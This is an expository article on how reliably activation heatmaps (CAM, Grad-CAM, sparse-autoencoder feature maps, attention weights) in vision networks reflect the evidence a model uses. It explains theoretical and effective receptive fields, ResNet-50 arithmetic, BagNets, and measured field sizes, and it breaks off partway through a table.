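# How reliably spatially localized activations show what a vision model attends to

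## What an activation at one position is taken to show

Image-recognition networks turn a photograph into a stack of small grids of numbers before they produce an answer. An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, at one grid position in one layer. The grids roughly keep the photograph's layout, so people who build or audit these networks often stretch a grid to the size of the photograph, colour it by activation strength and lay it on top. If a bright spot lands on a dog's head, they conclude that the network used the head.

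A bright spot in an activation map shows what the model attends to only if the pixels under it caused the strong activation and the network's output depends on that activation.

### From pixels to a grid

A convolutional neural network slides small filters, often three positions wide and high, across the image. At each position, the filter multiplies the numbers it covers by learned weights and adds up the results. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps, or channels. The next layer's filters slide over these feature maps instead of the pixels. Some layers move their filters two positions at a time, which halves the width and height of the grid.

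*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a widely used network that halves the width and height of its input five times, reducing an image of 224×224 pixels to grids of 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions a side. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels, so it outputs 2,048 numbers at each of 49 positions. Global average pooling averages each channel over the 49 positions, and a linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into one score for each of 1,000 classes.

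The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) splits an image into a grid of square patches and maps the pixel values of each patch to a vector, called a patch token. Patches of 32×32 pixels on a 224×224 image give 7×7 tokens, the same grid as in ResNet-50. The model adds a learned position vector to each token. It computes the class scores only from an extra classification token, which belongs to no patch.

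Tokens exchange information through self-attention. In every layer, each token produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the keys of all tokens and converts the similarities into positive attention weights that add up to one. It then mixes the values of all tokens in those proportions and adds the mixture to the original token. Several "heads" do this in parallel with different learned parameters. A patch token can thus hold information from anywhere in the image after a single layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that already drew on most of the image. Because the layer adds the mixture to the old vector instead of replacing it, there is still some reason to expect a token to describe its own patch.

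### From a grid to a heatmap

Stretching the coarse grid to the size of the image is called upsampling. Software usually scales positions in proportion, so in a 7×7 grid over a 224×224 image, each cell covers 32×32 pixels, and the cell in row 1, column 7 covers the top right corner. It then smooths the borders between cells by interpolation, producing a heatmap of 50,176 pixel values from 49 numbers. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) object in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that this smoothness leads non-experts to believe that the method has estimated a value for every pixel. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the choice of interpolation also changes the heatmap, even when the network stays the same.

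A single feature map belongs to no class in particular. To get a heatmap for "dog", one has to combine the channels, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, did this with the class activation map, or CAM:

$$M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c\, f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c=\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at grid position $(x,y)$ in the last convolutional layer, $w_k^c$ is the weight that the final linear layer gives to channel $k$ for class $c$, $M_c(x,y)$ is the value of the map, and $S_c$ is the class score. (The sum omits the average's division by 49, which only changes the scale.) Suppose a grid position has activations of 3 and 1 in two channels whose weights for "dog" are 2 and −1. Its map value is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5, so it contributes exactly 5 points to the dog score.

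CAM works only where the feature maps pass through global average pooling straight into the linear layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, lifted this restriction by replacing the fixed weights with gradients:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c\, f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

As in CAM, $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at one grid position, and $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ before the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. $N$ is the number of positions (49 in the example). The derivative is the rate at which the score changes as that one activation increases. Its average over all positions is the channel's weight $\alpha_k^c$. In the heatmap $L_c$, taking the maximum with zero (ReLU) removes negative values, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only features that raise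 the score. On a network of the CAM type, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. The usual last step, dividing the map by its maximum, removes that factor. It also gives any map with a positive value a spot of full brightness, however low the class score.

Much current work displays the activations themselves, without using a class score. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the standard tool for extracting concepts from the activations of large pretrained models. A sparse autoencoder learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a "feature" that should correspond to one visual concept, and each patch gets a number for how strongly the feature is present. A feature's numbers can be drawn over the image as another 7×7 heatmap, or a finer one if the patches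 are smaller. *NeuronEye* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about images, presents such maps as the model's "visual focus".

### Three questions and two steps

People use a map of a unit's activations to judge three things: where the unit is active, which pixels made it active there, and whether the model's output depends on that activity. The map shows only where the unit is active. Identifying the evidence, meaning the image content whose change would change the output, also requires linking the pixels to the activation and the activation to the output.

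Either step can fail alone, even in an image of two pixels. Call the left pixel *l* and the right pixel *r*, and suppose the network has one activation at each position. Suppose first that the network copies *r* into its left activation, keeps its right activation at zero and outputs the left one. With *l* = 0 and *r* = 1, the heatmap is bright on the left. The output depends on the left activation, but the first step fails because that activation depends only on *r*, so changing *l* has no effect. Now suppose that the network copies each pixel into the activation at the same position and outputs only the right activation. With *l* = 1 and *r* = 0, the heatmap is again bright on the left, and the left pixel is the cause. The second step fails because the output does not depend on the left activation, so it stays the same whatever value *l* takes.

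In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced the activations of sparse-autoencoder features in a trained vision transformer back to the image patches that drove them. One feature, which they labelled "Despair", was strongest on a patch of background floor, but the patches that drove it showed spilled pills elsewhere in the image. It appeared only when the pills occurred together with a frowning face. Anyone naming the feature from the patch where it was strongest would have called it a floor detector. Han and colleagues sorted the first 100 features of each layer by hand, and the share that were strongest away from their causes peaked at about 14 percent, in layer 22. They acknowledge that this sorting is subjective.

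*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the image regions where selected features are active affect an aircraft classifier's output. Blurring those regions lowered the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did, especially when the blur also covered neighbouring cells. The regions therefore affected the output, but blurring changes everything the network computes from those pixels, so the result does not show whether the selected features carried the information. The paper concludes that single features are not necessarily decisive.

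A dark area in a class activation map (CAM) doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored that part of the image. A pixel under a cell with zero activation in every channel gets a CAM value of zero, but *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) shows that the class score can still respond to that pixel, because it may feed an active cell some distance away. In the paper's example photograph of a bird, CAM marked mainly the head, while the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels was high over most of the bird, but also over some of the background.

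How much remains uncertain at each step depends on the type of map. In a CAM, most of the second step follows from the formula, because deleting a cell lowers the class score by exactly that cell's share. But the probabilities depend on differences between scores, so a cell that adds 5 points to both "dog" and "wolf" does not help decide between them. Grad-CAM gives a weaker guarantee because its gradients describe very small changes, and averaging them over the grid discards any differences in how the network treats different positions. A raw activation map gives no guarantee about the output.

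None of these maps establishes the first step. Zhou and colleagues expected each unit to respond to a pattern somewhere within its receptive field, the region of pixels that can influence it. Upsampling places that pattern in one square of 32×32 pixels, which is usually far smaller than the receptive field. This relies on the assumption that only the pixels underneath a feature-map position influence it. Zhang and Günther (2026) state that assumption in *FAME* and report experiments in which deeper networks violate it.

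The assumption seemed safe for decent reasons. In a convolutional network, moving an object by 32 pixels moves the activations it produces in the last grid by about one cell, and Mucsányi and colleagues credit this property for CAM's practical success. The boxes that Zhou and colleagues drew around bright regions also located objects well. Their network was trained without marked boxes, but with some hand-made rules for choosing boxes, its localization error on the test images was 37.1 percent, compared with 34.2 percent for an older network trained with marked boxes.

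Still, a trace can move with the object without lying on top of it. A filter that always responded one cell to the left of its object would pass the same test. Training a classifier does not rule out such an offset either, because the classifier learns from one label per image, which constrains only the sum over all cells. Mucsányi and colleagues compare CAM with segmentation networks, which learn from a label for every pixel and so are penalized when a cell represents the wrong place.

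### The transposed grid

Carmichael and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about classifiers that justify a decision by matching a grid cell to a stored example from the training images ("this looks like that"). These classifiers show the match by upsampling. The paper notes that the upsampling rule ignores what happens inside the network, so simply transposing the grid would break it.

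Suppose ResNet-50 is given a photograph with a dog in the top right corner, and the CAM for "dog" peaks in row 1, column 7 of the final 7×7 grid. An operation added after the last convolutional layer then swaps rows and columns, which moves the activation in row 1, column 7 to row 7, column 1. Global average pooling still adds up the same 49 cells, so every class score stays the same for every photograph, and so does the effect of changing any pixel. The evidence is still the dog in the top right corner, but the upsampled heatmap now peaks at the bottom left, over grass.

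Nobody builds classifiers this way, and anyone who knew about the swap could undo it before drawing the map. Mucsányi and colleagues also call the worst cases, where the map misses the responsible pixels altogether, pretty artificial. Ordinary convolutions compute each cell from a neighbourhood around the same place, so displacement in real networks is a matter of degree. Still, the example shows that neither a network's accuracy nor the look of its heatmap can confirm that the cells lie over the pixels that caused their activations, so confirming this requires a measurement on the network in question.

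### Two meanings of "attends to"

The phrase "the model attends to the dog" has two meanings in this literature. For transformers, it can refer to attention weights, as when Dosovitskiy and colleagues trace attention from the output token back to the image and conclude that the model attends to regions relevant for classification. It can also mean that the model uses the dog as evidence for its output, which is how most people outside the field would take it.

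A token's attention weight may not show how much the model relies on the image patch at that position. The weight gives the share that the token's value has in a mixture. If that value is close to zero, a large weight adds almost nothing, and if the token has already absorbed information from other patches, the weight brings in their content as well. People also speak of what convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 attend to, although these networks have no attention weights. Attention weights, like heatmaps, are only possible evidence of what a model attends to.

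### Checking a model for the wrong cue

The difference matters when someone uses a heatmap to check whether a model is right for the wrong reasons. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a car classifier that relies on the highway in the background. It does well when cars appear on highways but can fail badly elsewhere.

Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to examine a network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images per class from an image search engine. The network reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test images. Its Grad-CAM maps were bright on faces and hairstyles, which suggested that it was using gender. In the training images, 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The researchers then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network reached 90 percent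 accuracy on a more balanced test set.

The heatmap suggested the correct diagnosis here, but other evidence also supported it. The network was mistaking female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors, and the count of the images explained why. Without such evidence, engineers can misread a displaced activation in two ways. If the map is bright on the road, they may look for a background problem that the car classifier does not have. They may also release a classifier because its map is bright on the car, when the activation there comes from the surrounding road.

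## Which pixels can influence an activation: the mathematics

An activation over a car can depend on the road beside it only if information from the road can reach the activation's grid position. In a convolutional network, filter widths and strides limit how far information travels, and one can calculate this limit without running the network. All pixels within the limit form the activation's theoretical receptive field. Pixels near the middle of this field usually have much more influence than pixels near its edge. The effective receptive field contains only the pixels whose influence is not negligible.

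### The theoretical receptive field

A filter three positions wide reads three neighbouring positions of the layer below. Each of these reads three positions one layer further down, but these ranges overlap, so two layers reach five positions rather than nine. A third layer brings the width to seven. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of three 3×3 convolutions, after which one activation has a theoretical receptive field of 7×7 pixels. In general, a filter of width *k* adds *k* − 1 positions to the width of the receptive field.

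The stride is the number of positions a filter moves at a time. After a layer with stride 2, neighbouring grid positions are two pixels apart, so every later filter reaches twice as far across the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, combine both effects in one formula:

$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

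Here $r$ is the width of the field in pixels, $L$ is the number of layers, and $k_l$ and $s_l$ are the filter width and stride of layer $l$. The product is the spacing, in pixels, of layer $l$'s input grid. If a network has several branches, all centred on the same pixel, its field is as wide as that of the widest branch.

For the last grid of ResNet-50, as He and colleagues designed it, the sum has these terms (1×1 filters add nothing):

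| Part of the network | Filters wider than 1×1 | Spacing of the grid they read | Added width |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | one 7×7 | 1 pixel | 6 |
| Max pooling (keeps the largest value) | one 3×3 | 2 pixels | 4 |
| First group of blocks | three 3×3 | 4 pixels | 24 |
| Second group | four 3×3 | 8 pixels | 64 |
| Third group | six 3×3 | 16 pixels | 192 |
| Fourth group | three 3×3 | 32 pixels | 192 |

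With the initial 1, the total is 483 pixels. PyTorch's *resnet50*, the version that many people use, has a slightly smaller field of 427 pixels. It moves the stride of 2 from a 1×1 filter to the 3×3 filter after it, so the first 3×3 filter in each of the last three groups reads a finer grid. *This actually looks like that* (Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues, 2024) gives the same figure of 427.

Both fields are wider than a 224-pixel image. In Araujo and colleagues' figures for the 483-pixel version, the top left cell's field extends 243 pixels to the right of the image's first pixel, and the bottom right cell's field starts 47 pixels before that pixel. Each of the 49 cells can therefore respond to every pixel. In the 427-pixel version, if every layer pads both sides equally, the theoretical field excludes only the last ten columns of pixels for cells in the first column and the last ten rows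 for cells in the first row.

The receptive field excludes much more of the image in older networks. In VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, each cell in the last 7×7 grid has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. The top left cell's field covers only the first 122 rows and columns of the photograph, so nothing in the right 102 columns can affect that cell.

The same arithmetic gives the centre of each field. In VGG-16, the centre of the top left cell's field is in the middle of the 32×32 square that upsampling assigns to that cell. In ResNet-50 with equal padding, it is at the square's top left corner. An upsampled ResNet-50 heatmap therefore shows activations about half a cell too far right and too far down, even if each cell responds mainly to the centre of its field.

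### What the limit guarantees

Changing pixels outside the theoretical receptive field cannot change the activation, because no chain of operations connects them to it. This holds for every image and every set of weights.

The guarantee depends on every operation being local. Batch normalization, which rescales activations by their mean and spread, is local when a trained network classifies an image, because it uses fixed statistics. During training, it calculates those statistics from all activations in the layer, which Araujo and colleagues point out widens the receptive field to the whole image.

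A pixel inside the receptive field may still have no influence on the activation. A filter with a stride larger than its width skips some positions, and a trained weight can be zero. For ResNet-50, the guarantee that pixels outside the field have no influence excludes almost no pixels, so whether a bright cell reflects the pixels underneath it depends on how influence is distributed inside the field.

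### How influence spreads inside the field

In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) derived this distribution for simplified networks. They measured the influence of a pixel $x_{i,j}$ on an activation $y$ by the derivative $\partial y/\partial x_{i,j}$.

Backpropagation computes these derivatives from the activation back to the image. It starts with a 1 at the chosen position in the last grid and a 0 at every other position. One layer down, the derivative at each position is the sum of the derivatives at all the positions it feeds, each multiplied by the filter weight that connects them. This is again a convolution, so the influence pattern after *n* layers is a single 1 convolved *n* times.

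In the simplest case, every layer has one channel, stride 1, no ReLU and filter weights that all equal 1. The derivative of the activation with respect to a pixel is then the number of paths from that pixel to the activation. A square filter of ones is the product of a row of ones and a column of ones, so we can count paths in each direction separately. For filters of width 2, the counts along one direction are rows of Pascal's triangle: 1, 1 for one layer; 1, 2, 1 for two; and 1, 3, 3, 1 for three.

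To prove this for any depth, Luo and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which turns convolution into multiplication. If $z$ stands for $e^{-j\omega}$, where $\omega$ is the frequency and $j$ the imaginary unit, the filter becomes $1+z$ and *n* layers become

$$(1+z)^n=\sum_{t=0}^{n}\binom{n}{t}z^t.$$

For $n$ layers with filters of width $k$, the influence of pixel $t$ is the coefficient of $z^t$ in $(1+z+\dots+z^{k-1})^n$, which counts the paths from that pixel to the activation. Three layers with width 3 give the counts 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel of the 7×7 field has 49 of the 729 paths and a corner pixel has one.

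Dividing the weights by *k*, so that they add up to one, turns the path counts into probabilities. The influence of a pixel is then the probability that a random walk of *n* steps ends there, if each step picks one of the filter's *k* positions with equal chance. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps of this kind is approximately Gaussian. One step has a variance of $(k^2-1)/12$, and the variances of independent steps add up, so the standard deviation after *n* layers is

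$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

With 20 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide and σ is about 3.7 pixels. Roughly 95 percent of the influence along that direction lies within two standard deviations of the centre, a span of about 15 pixels. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide, but the same range spans only about 29 pixels. Quadrupling the depth makes the theoretical field about four times as wide but the effective field only twice as wide.

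In the 20-layer network, only one of about 3.5 billion paths along a row starts at the outermost pixel of the receptive field. That pixel could in principle change the activation, but in this model its effect would be negligible.

Luo and colleagues checked the result on artificial networks by plotting size against depth on logarithmic scales. Theory predicts a slope of 0.5 for the width of the effective field and −0.5 for its share of the theoretical field. The fitted slopes were 0.56 and −0.43.

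### Random and lopsided filters

Real networks start training with random weights, which are negative about as often as positive. The average derivative is then zero everywhere, so Luo and colleagues calculated its variance instead. If the weights are independent and have the same variance, each layer convolves the map of variances with a filter of ones and multiplies it by a constant. The variance therefore has the same Gaussian shape as the path counts. The typical size of the derivative is the square root of the variance, so it follows a Gaussian √2 times as wide, about 21 pixels instead of 15 in the 20-layer example.

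The derivation also covers filters with unequal positive weights, provided every layer uses the same ones. If $w(m)$ is the weight at offset $m$ from the filter's middle and the weights sum to one, the centre of influence moves by

$$\mu=n\sum_m m\,w(m).$$

Suppose each of 20 layers gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the left, middle and right positions. Each layer then shifts the centre of the region that influences an activation 0.3 pixels to the left. After 20 layers, the activation responds mainly to pixels around a point 6 pixels to its left, with a standard deviation of 3.5 pixels. The shift grows in proportion to depth, while the spread grows with the square root of depth, so a small asymmetry in the same direction in every layer can make an activation respond mainly to pixels away from its own position. In real networks, filters favour different directions and the shifts may cancel,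 but this is not guaranteed.

### ReLU, strides, dilation and shortcuts

A ReLU replaces negative activations with zero. In the backward calculation, it passes a derivative where the activation was positive and blocks it elsewhere. Luo and colleagues assumed that activations are symmetric around zero and that the blocking is independent of the weights and of the derivatives arriving from above. On average, each ReLU then only multiplies the variance by a constant. They give the constant as 1/4. It should be 1/2 for a ReLU that passes the derivative half the time, but the shape of the influence pattern does not depend on it. The pattern on a single image can look quite different from a Gaussian. Luo and colleagues obtained their smoothest Gaussians by averaging over 100 runs with different weights and inputs. If the chosen activation is zero after the ReLU, no pixel has any influence by this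 measure.

Subsampling, such as with a stride of 2, enlarges the effective field much faster than extra layers do. Luo and colleagues treat it as a kind of dilation in their *Supplementary Material for Understanding the Effective Receptive Field* (2016). A dilated filter leaves gaps between the positions it reads, so a width-3 filter with a dilation of 8 spans 17 positions. If a filter reads positions *d* pixels apart, its steps are *d* times as long and its contribution to the variance is *d*² times as large.

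Luo and colleagues tried both changes on a 15-layer network, replacing three layers with stride-2 layers or with layers dilated by 2, 4 and 8. Both enlarged the effective field significantly. With equal weights, the formula predicts that the dilations widen the central zone from about 13 to 32 pixels, while the theoretical field grows from 31 to 53. The dilated network's influence pattern was rectangular rather than round. A Gaussian pattern requires many steps of comparable size, but in the equal-weight model the layer dilated by 8 contributes two thirds of the variance.

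The same calculation for ResNet-50, using the layers in the table and treating max pooling as an average, gives a standard deviation of 57 pixels. Two standard deviations either side of the center span about 229 pixels, slightly more than the width of the image, out of a receptive field of 483. But nine layers contribute 94 percent of the variance, so the Gaussian is only a rough fit.

Shortcuts reduce the 229-pixel estimate for ResNet-50. Each block in the network adds its result to its own input, so information can pass through the block's filters or skip them, and *D* blocks give 2^*D* possible routes. Luo and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a sum of Gaussians, one for each number of skipped blocks, weighted by how many routes skip that many. The most common routes skip half the blocks, which makes their Gaussian narrower than the widest one by a factor of √2. This reduces the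 estimate to about 162 pixels, or five cells of the final grid. Even in this simplified model, a cell responds to a much larger area than the one square that upsampling colours in. The shortcuts leave the theoretical field unchanged because the route through every filter still exists.

### What training does to the assumptions

The Gaussian result relies on assumptions that hold reasonably well in a newly initialized network. Training breaks most of them.

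After training, the weights are no longer independent random numbers. *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) compared the filters of VGG networks before and after training. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first, meaning that neighbouring weights became more alike. On CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures, this happened in layers 2 to 6 but not in layers 1, 7 and 8. This partly supports the simple theory, since smoother filters are closer to the all-ones filters that Luo and colleagues started from. But trained layers also differ from one another, whereas the derivation treats them as alike.

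The derivation multiplies the variance of the weights by the variance of the derivatives, which is valid only if the two are independent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinearities generally break this condition. Training is another reason the condition fails, because it adjusts all layers jointly to reduce the same error. ReLU gates in a trained network open where the image contains patterns the filters have learned, so an object near the edge of the receptive field might open many gates while a plain background in the middle opens few.

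The derivation uses one channel per layer, although Luo and colleagues write that similar results for several channels follow easily. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference thought it less obvious that the same arguments would hold for several channels, and noted that the paper did not discuss batch normalization, which might help justify the assumptions about ReLU. In a trained network, different channels can carry different patterns, and their contributions can reinforce or cancel one another.

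The biggest difficulty in applying the theory to heatmaps is that it describes averages. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* obtains a clean field only by adding up positive derivatives over a large amount of data. Someone reading a heatmap wants to know what happened in one photograph, where the strongest influence may lie well off-centre. The average can be symmetric even if the influence is lopsided in every image, as long as it leans in different directions from image to image.

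Pixels outside the theoretical receptive field have no influence on an activation, and central pixels within it have more paths to the activation than pixels near its edge. Training changes neither fact. How much of the Gaussian pattern remains after training must be measured, and Luo and colleagues found that effective receptive fields grew during training.

### Attention removes the limit

A vision transformer has no comparable limit. In a simplified attention layer with one head, the new token at position *i* is

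$$z_i'=z_i+\sum_j A_{ij}v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot\kappa_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_i\cdot\kappa_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $q_i$, $\kappa_j$ and $v_j$ are the query, key and value vectors, $d$ is the length of the key vectors, and the sums run over all tokens. An exponential is never zero, so every patch can influence every token after a single layer. A stack of 3×3 convolutions with stride 1 would need 223 layers before every position could respond to every pixel of a 224-pixel image.

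Many of these influences may be tiny. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention heads attend by averaging the distances between patches, weighted by attention, and treated the result as an analogue of receptive field size. Some heads in the lowest layers consistently attended only to nearby patches, and the average distance increased with depth. But this locality was learned, and another photograph or further training could change the heads' weights. Because the attention weights depend on the image, one also cannot count paths in advance, as one can in a convolutional network. The architecture alone does not rule out any patch as the cause of a bright patch token.

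### BagNets: a small field by design

A designer can also make the theoretical field small enough for the guarantee to be useful. Brendel and Bethge (2019) did this in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* with a family of networks called BagNets. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, which do not widen the field. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 have fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels.

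*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses BagNet-33 to help diagnose a muscle disease, reports that the network keeps one 3×3 filter near the input and one in the first block of each of its four groups. The first three groups have a stride of 2. The receptive field formula then gives 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 33 pixels.

To classify an image, a BagNet computes 2,048 numbers from each small patch, uses a linear layer to turn them into a score for every class, and averages the scores of all patches. Brendel and Bethge explain in *bag of local features models*, the page that accompanies their code, that feeding in the whole image is equivalent to cutting it into overlapping patches. The network ignores how the patches are arranged, much as a word count ignores word order.

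The calculation has the same form as a CAM, as Brendel and Bethge acknowledge. They object that a CAM's features come from the whole image, so it is unclear how the map relates to the pixels. In a BagNet, by construction, a bright cell for "dog" can only come from the 33×33 pixels in its field, and its value divided by the number of patches is exactly what that patch adds to the dog score. The heatmap still doesn't show which pixels inside the patch mattered.

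Brendel and Bethge expected the restriction to reduce accuracy more than it did. They measured how often the correct ImageNet class was among a network's five highest-scoring classes. BagNet-17 reached 80.5 percent, about the same as AlexNet, a 2012 network whose theoretical field is 195 pixels wide. BagNet-33 reached 87.6 percent. Before deep learning, the best classifiers that counted local features reached up to 75 percent, while an ensemble of He and colleagues' residual networks reached 96.4 percent on the test images. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the grid less.

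The heatmaps showed that BagNets use some cues a human would hardly choose. They often recognized the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, since people in the training photographs tend to hold the fish up. A BagNet classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the edges of some cucumber pieces looked like apples. In a ResNet-50 heatmap, the activation over the fingers could have come from the fish next to them, but in a BagNet it can depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide.

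Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks work partly like BagNets. They masked the 100 patches of 8×8 pixels that BagNet-17 scored highest and measured how much probability other networks still gave to their leading class. For ResNet-50, this probability fell to 0.26 on average, compared with 0.38 when they masked the patches chosen by DeepLIFT, an attribution method with full access to ResNet-50. They also masked separate parts of an image one at a time and then all together. In VGG-16, the separate effects nearly added up to the joint effect when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper networks showed stronger interactions. These results suggest that ordinary networks rely on much of the same local evidence as BagNets, but they do not show that the activations of ordinary networks lie over that evidence.

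### What others built on BagNets

Security researchers use small receptive fields to limit the influence of an attacker who can change one patch of an image at will. *PatchGuard* (2020) builds classifiers on this principle, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) extends it to object detectors. If the patch is *p* pixels wide, the receptive field is *r* pixels wide and the grid positions are *s* pixels apart, the attacker can alter at most ⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉ positions along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch, that is 8 positions in BagNet-33. For ResNet-50, the formula gives 17, but the grid has only 7 positions along each axis, so the attacker may be able to alter all of them.

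The same restriction can be applied to time. TU Delft (2024) published versions of Video BagNet whose activations depend on at most 1, 9, 17 or 33 frames. Networks with short temporal receptive fields were robust to changes in the order of an action's parts, while those with longer ones were sensitive to them.

Djoumessi and colleagues applied BagNets to "this looks like that" classifiers, whose stored training examples are called prototypes. The classifiers had to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in eye scans. In a ResNet-50 version, the prototypes' true receptive fields covered almost the entire retina. In a BagNet-33 version, each prototype was a 33×33-pixel patch, and an eye specialist could describe each of the five disease prototypes without seeing its context. In 40 test scans that a specialist had marked, 84 percent of the highlighted patches contained drusen.

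To check that the model relied on those patches, the researchers masked everything except the five best matches for each prototype. The AUC, the chance that the model ranks a diseased scan above a healthy one, barely changed, from 0.9916 to 0.9918. This result was likely because the score uses only those five matches anyway. The model recognized 94.0 percent of the diseased test scans, while an ordinary ResNet-50 recognized 99.2 percent. An unrestricted BagNet without prototypes recognized 97.6 percent, so the small field explains only part of the gap. Drusen suit the method because they fit into a 33-pixel patch, and Djoumessi and colleagues caution that other diseases may need a different field size.

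Some later designs weaken the guarantee to use more context. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) combines a BagNet with attention and produces a heatmap for each stage of an eye disease. The paper describes the model as capturing long-range dependencies in an interpretable way. But once attention mixes information from distant patches, a bright cell in the heatmap can depend on pixels far outside the BagNet's small receptive field.

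## Measured influence in trained networks

Training changes the filter weights that determine how far a pixel's influence spreads, so researchers measure the effective receptive field on the trained network. They either calculate how strongly an activation responds to a tiny change in each pixel or cover part of the image and record how much the activation changes.

### Gradients from one position

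To measure with gradients, a researcher runs a photograph through the network, chooses one position in the grid and backpropagates a gradient of 1 from there to the pixels. The result is one number per pixel and colour, the rate at which the activation changes with that value. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* gives a recipe for networks with a final grid of 7×7 positions:

$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(4,4),\qquad G_n(u,v)=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\frac{\partial F}{\partial I_n(u,v,c)},\qquad R(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\,G_n(u,v)\big)$$

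$F$ is the average of the $K$ channels at the central position (row 4, column 4). $I_n(u,v,c)$ is the value of colour $c$ at pixel $(u,v)$ of image $n$, and $G_n$ is that pixel's influence on $F$. $R$ is the average of $G_n$ over $N$ images. The last step is to fit a two-dimensional Gaussian to $R$ and report its standard deviation.

Taking the maximum with zero keeps only pixels whose brightening raises the activation. Without it, positive and negative influences from different images would cancel out. Other researchers take the absolute value of the gradient or square it. Squaring a Gaussian makes it narrower by a factor of √2, so a field with a standard deviation of 63 pixels without squaring would have one of about 45 pixels with it. Sizes from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers treat the gradients the same way.

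### Covering parts of the image

An older method needs no gradients. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) covered an 11×11-pixel square of an image with random values, ran the altered image through the network and recorded how much a unit's activation changed. They moved the square across the image three pixels at a time, which took about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. The changes form a map of which parts of the image affect the unit's activation.

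They did this for the photographs that activated each unit most strongly, shifted each map to center the unit's position, and averaged the maps. In the last pooling layer of two networks with the AlexNet design, the regions were about 70 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical receptive field of 195 pixels. As with averaged gradients, averaging the maps can hide a displacement whose direction varies between photographs.

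Covering a square of the image tests a much larger change than a gradient does, but it also adds something new to the image. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares and noise create sharp edges, which may themselves be features of some class. Blurring avoids these edges but may leave the information in place, because modern networks perform well on heavily blurred images.

### Convolutional networks

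Luo and colleagues used gradients to compare networks before and after training. One, a residual network with 16 blocks, was trained on the CamVid dataset to label each part of a street scene. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards, so even after training it covered only about 7 percent of the theoretical field's area.

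Luo and colleagues also trained a 17-block network without downsampling on the 32×32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, where it reached 89 percent accuracy. Its theoretical receptive field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. The effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the image. They suggested that deep layers may therefore keep more information about position than people had assumed.

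These results are from 2016. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* later measured nine ResNet variants that PyTorch supplies ready-trained on ImageNet, using photographs of birds. For five of them, the fitted Gaussians had these standard deviations at the central position of the last grid:

| Network | Theoretical field (pixels) | Standard deviation, horizontal and vertical (pixels) |
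|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 77 and 74 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96 and 97 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 65 and 62 |
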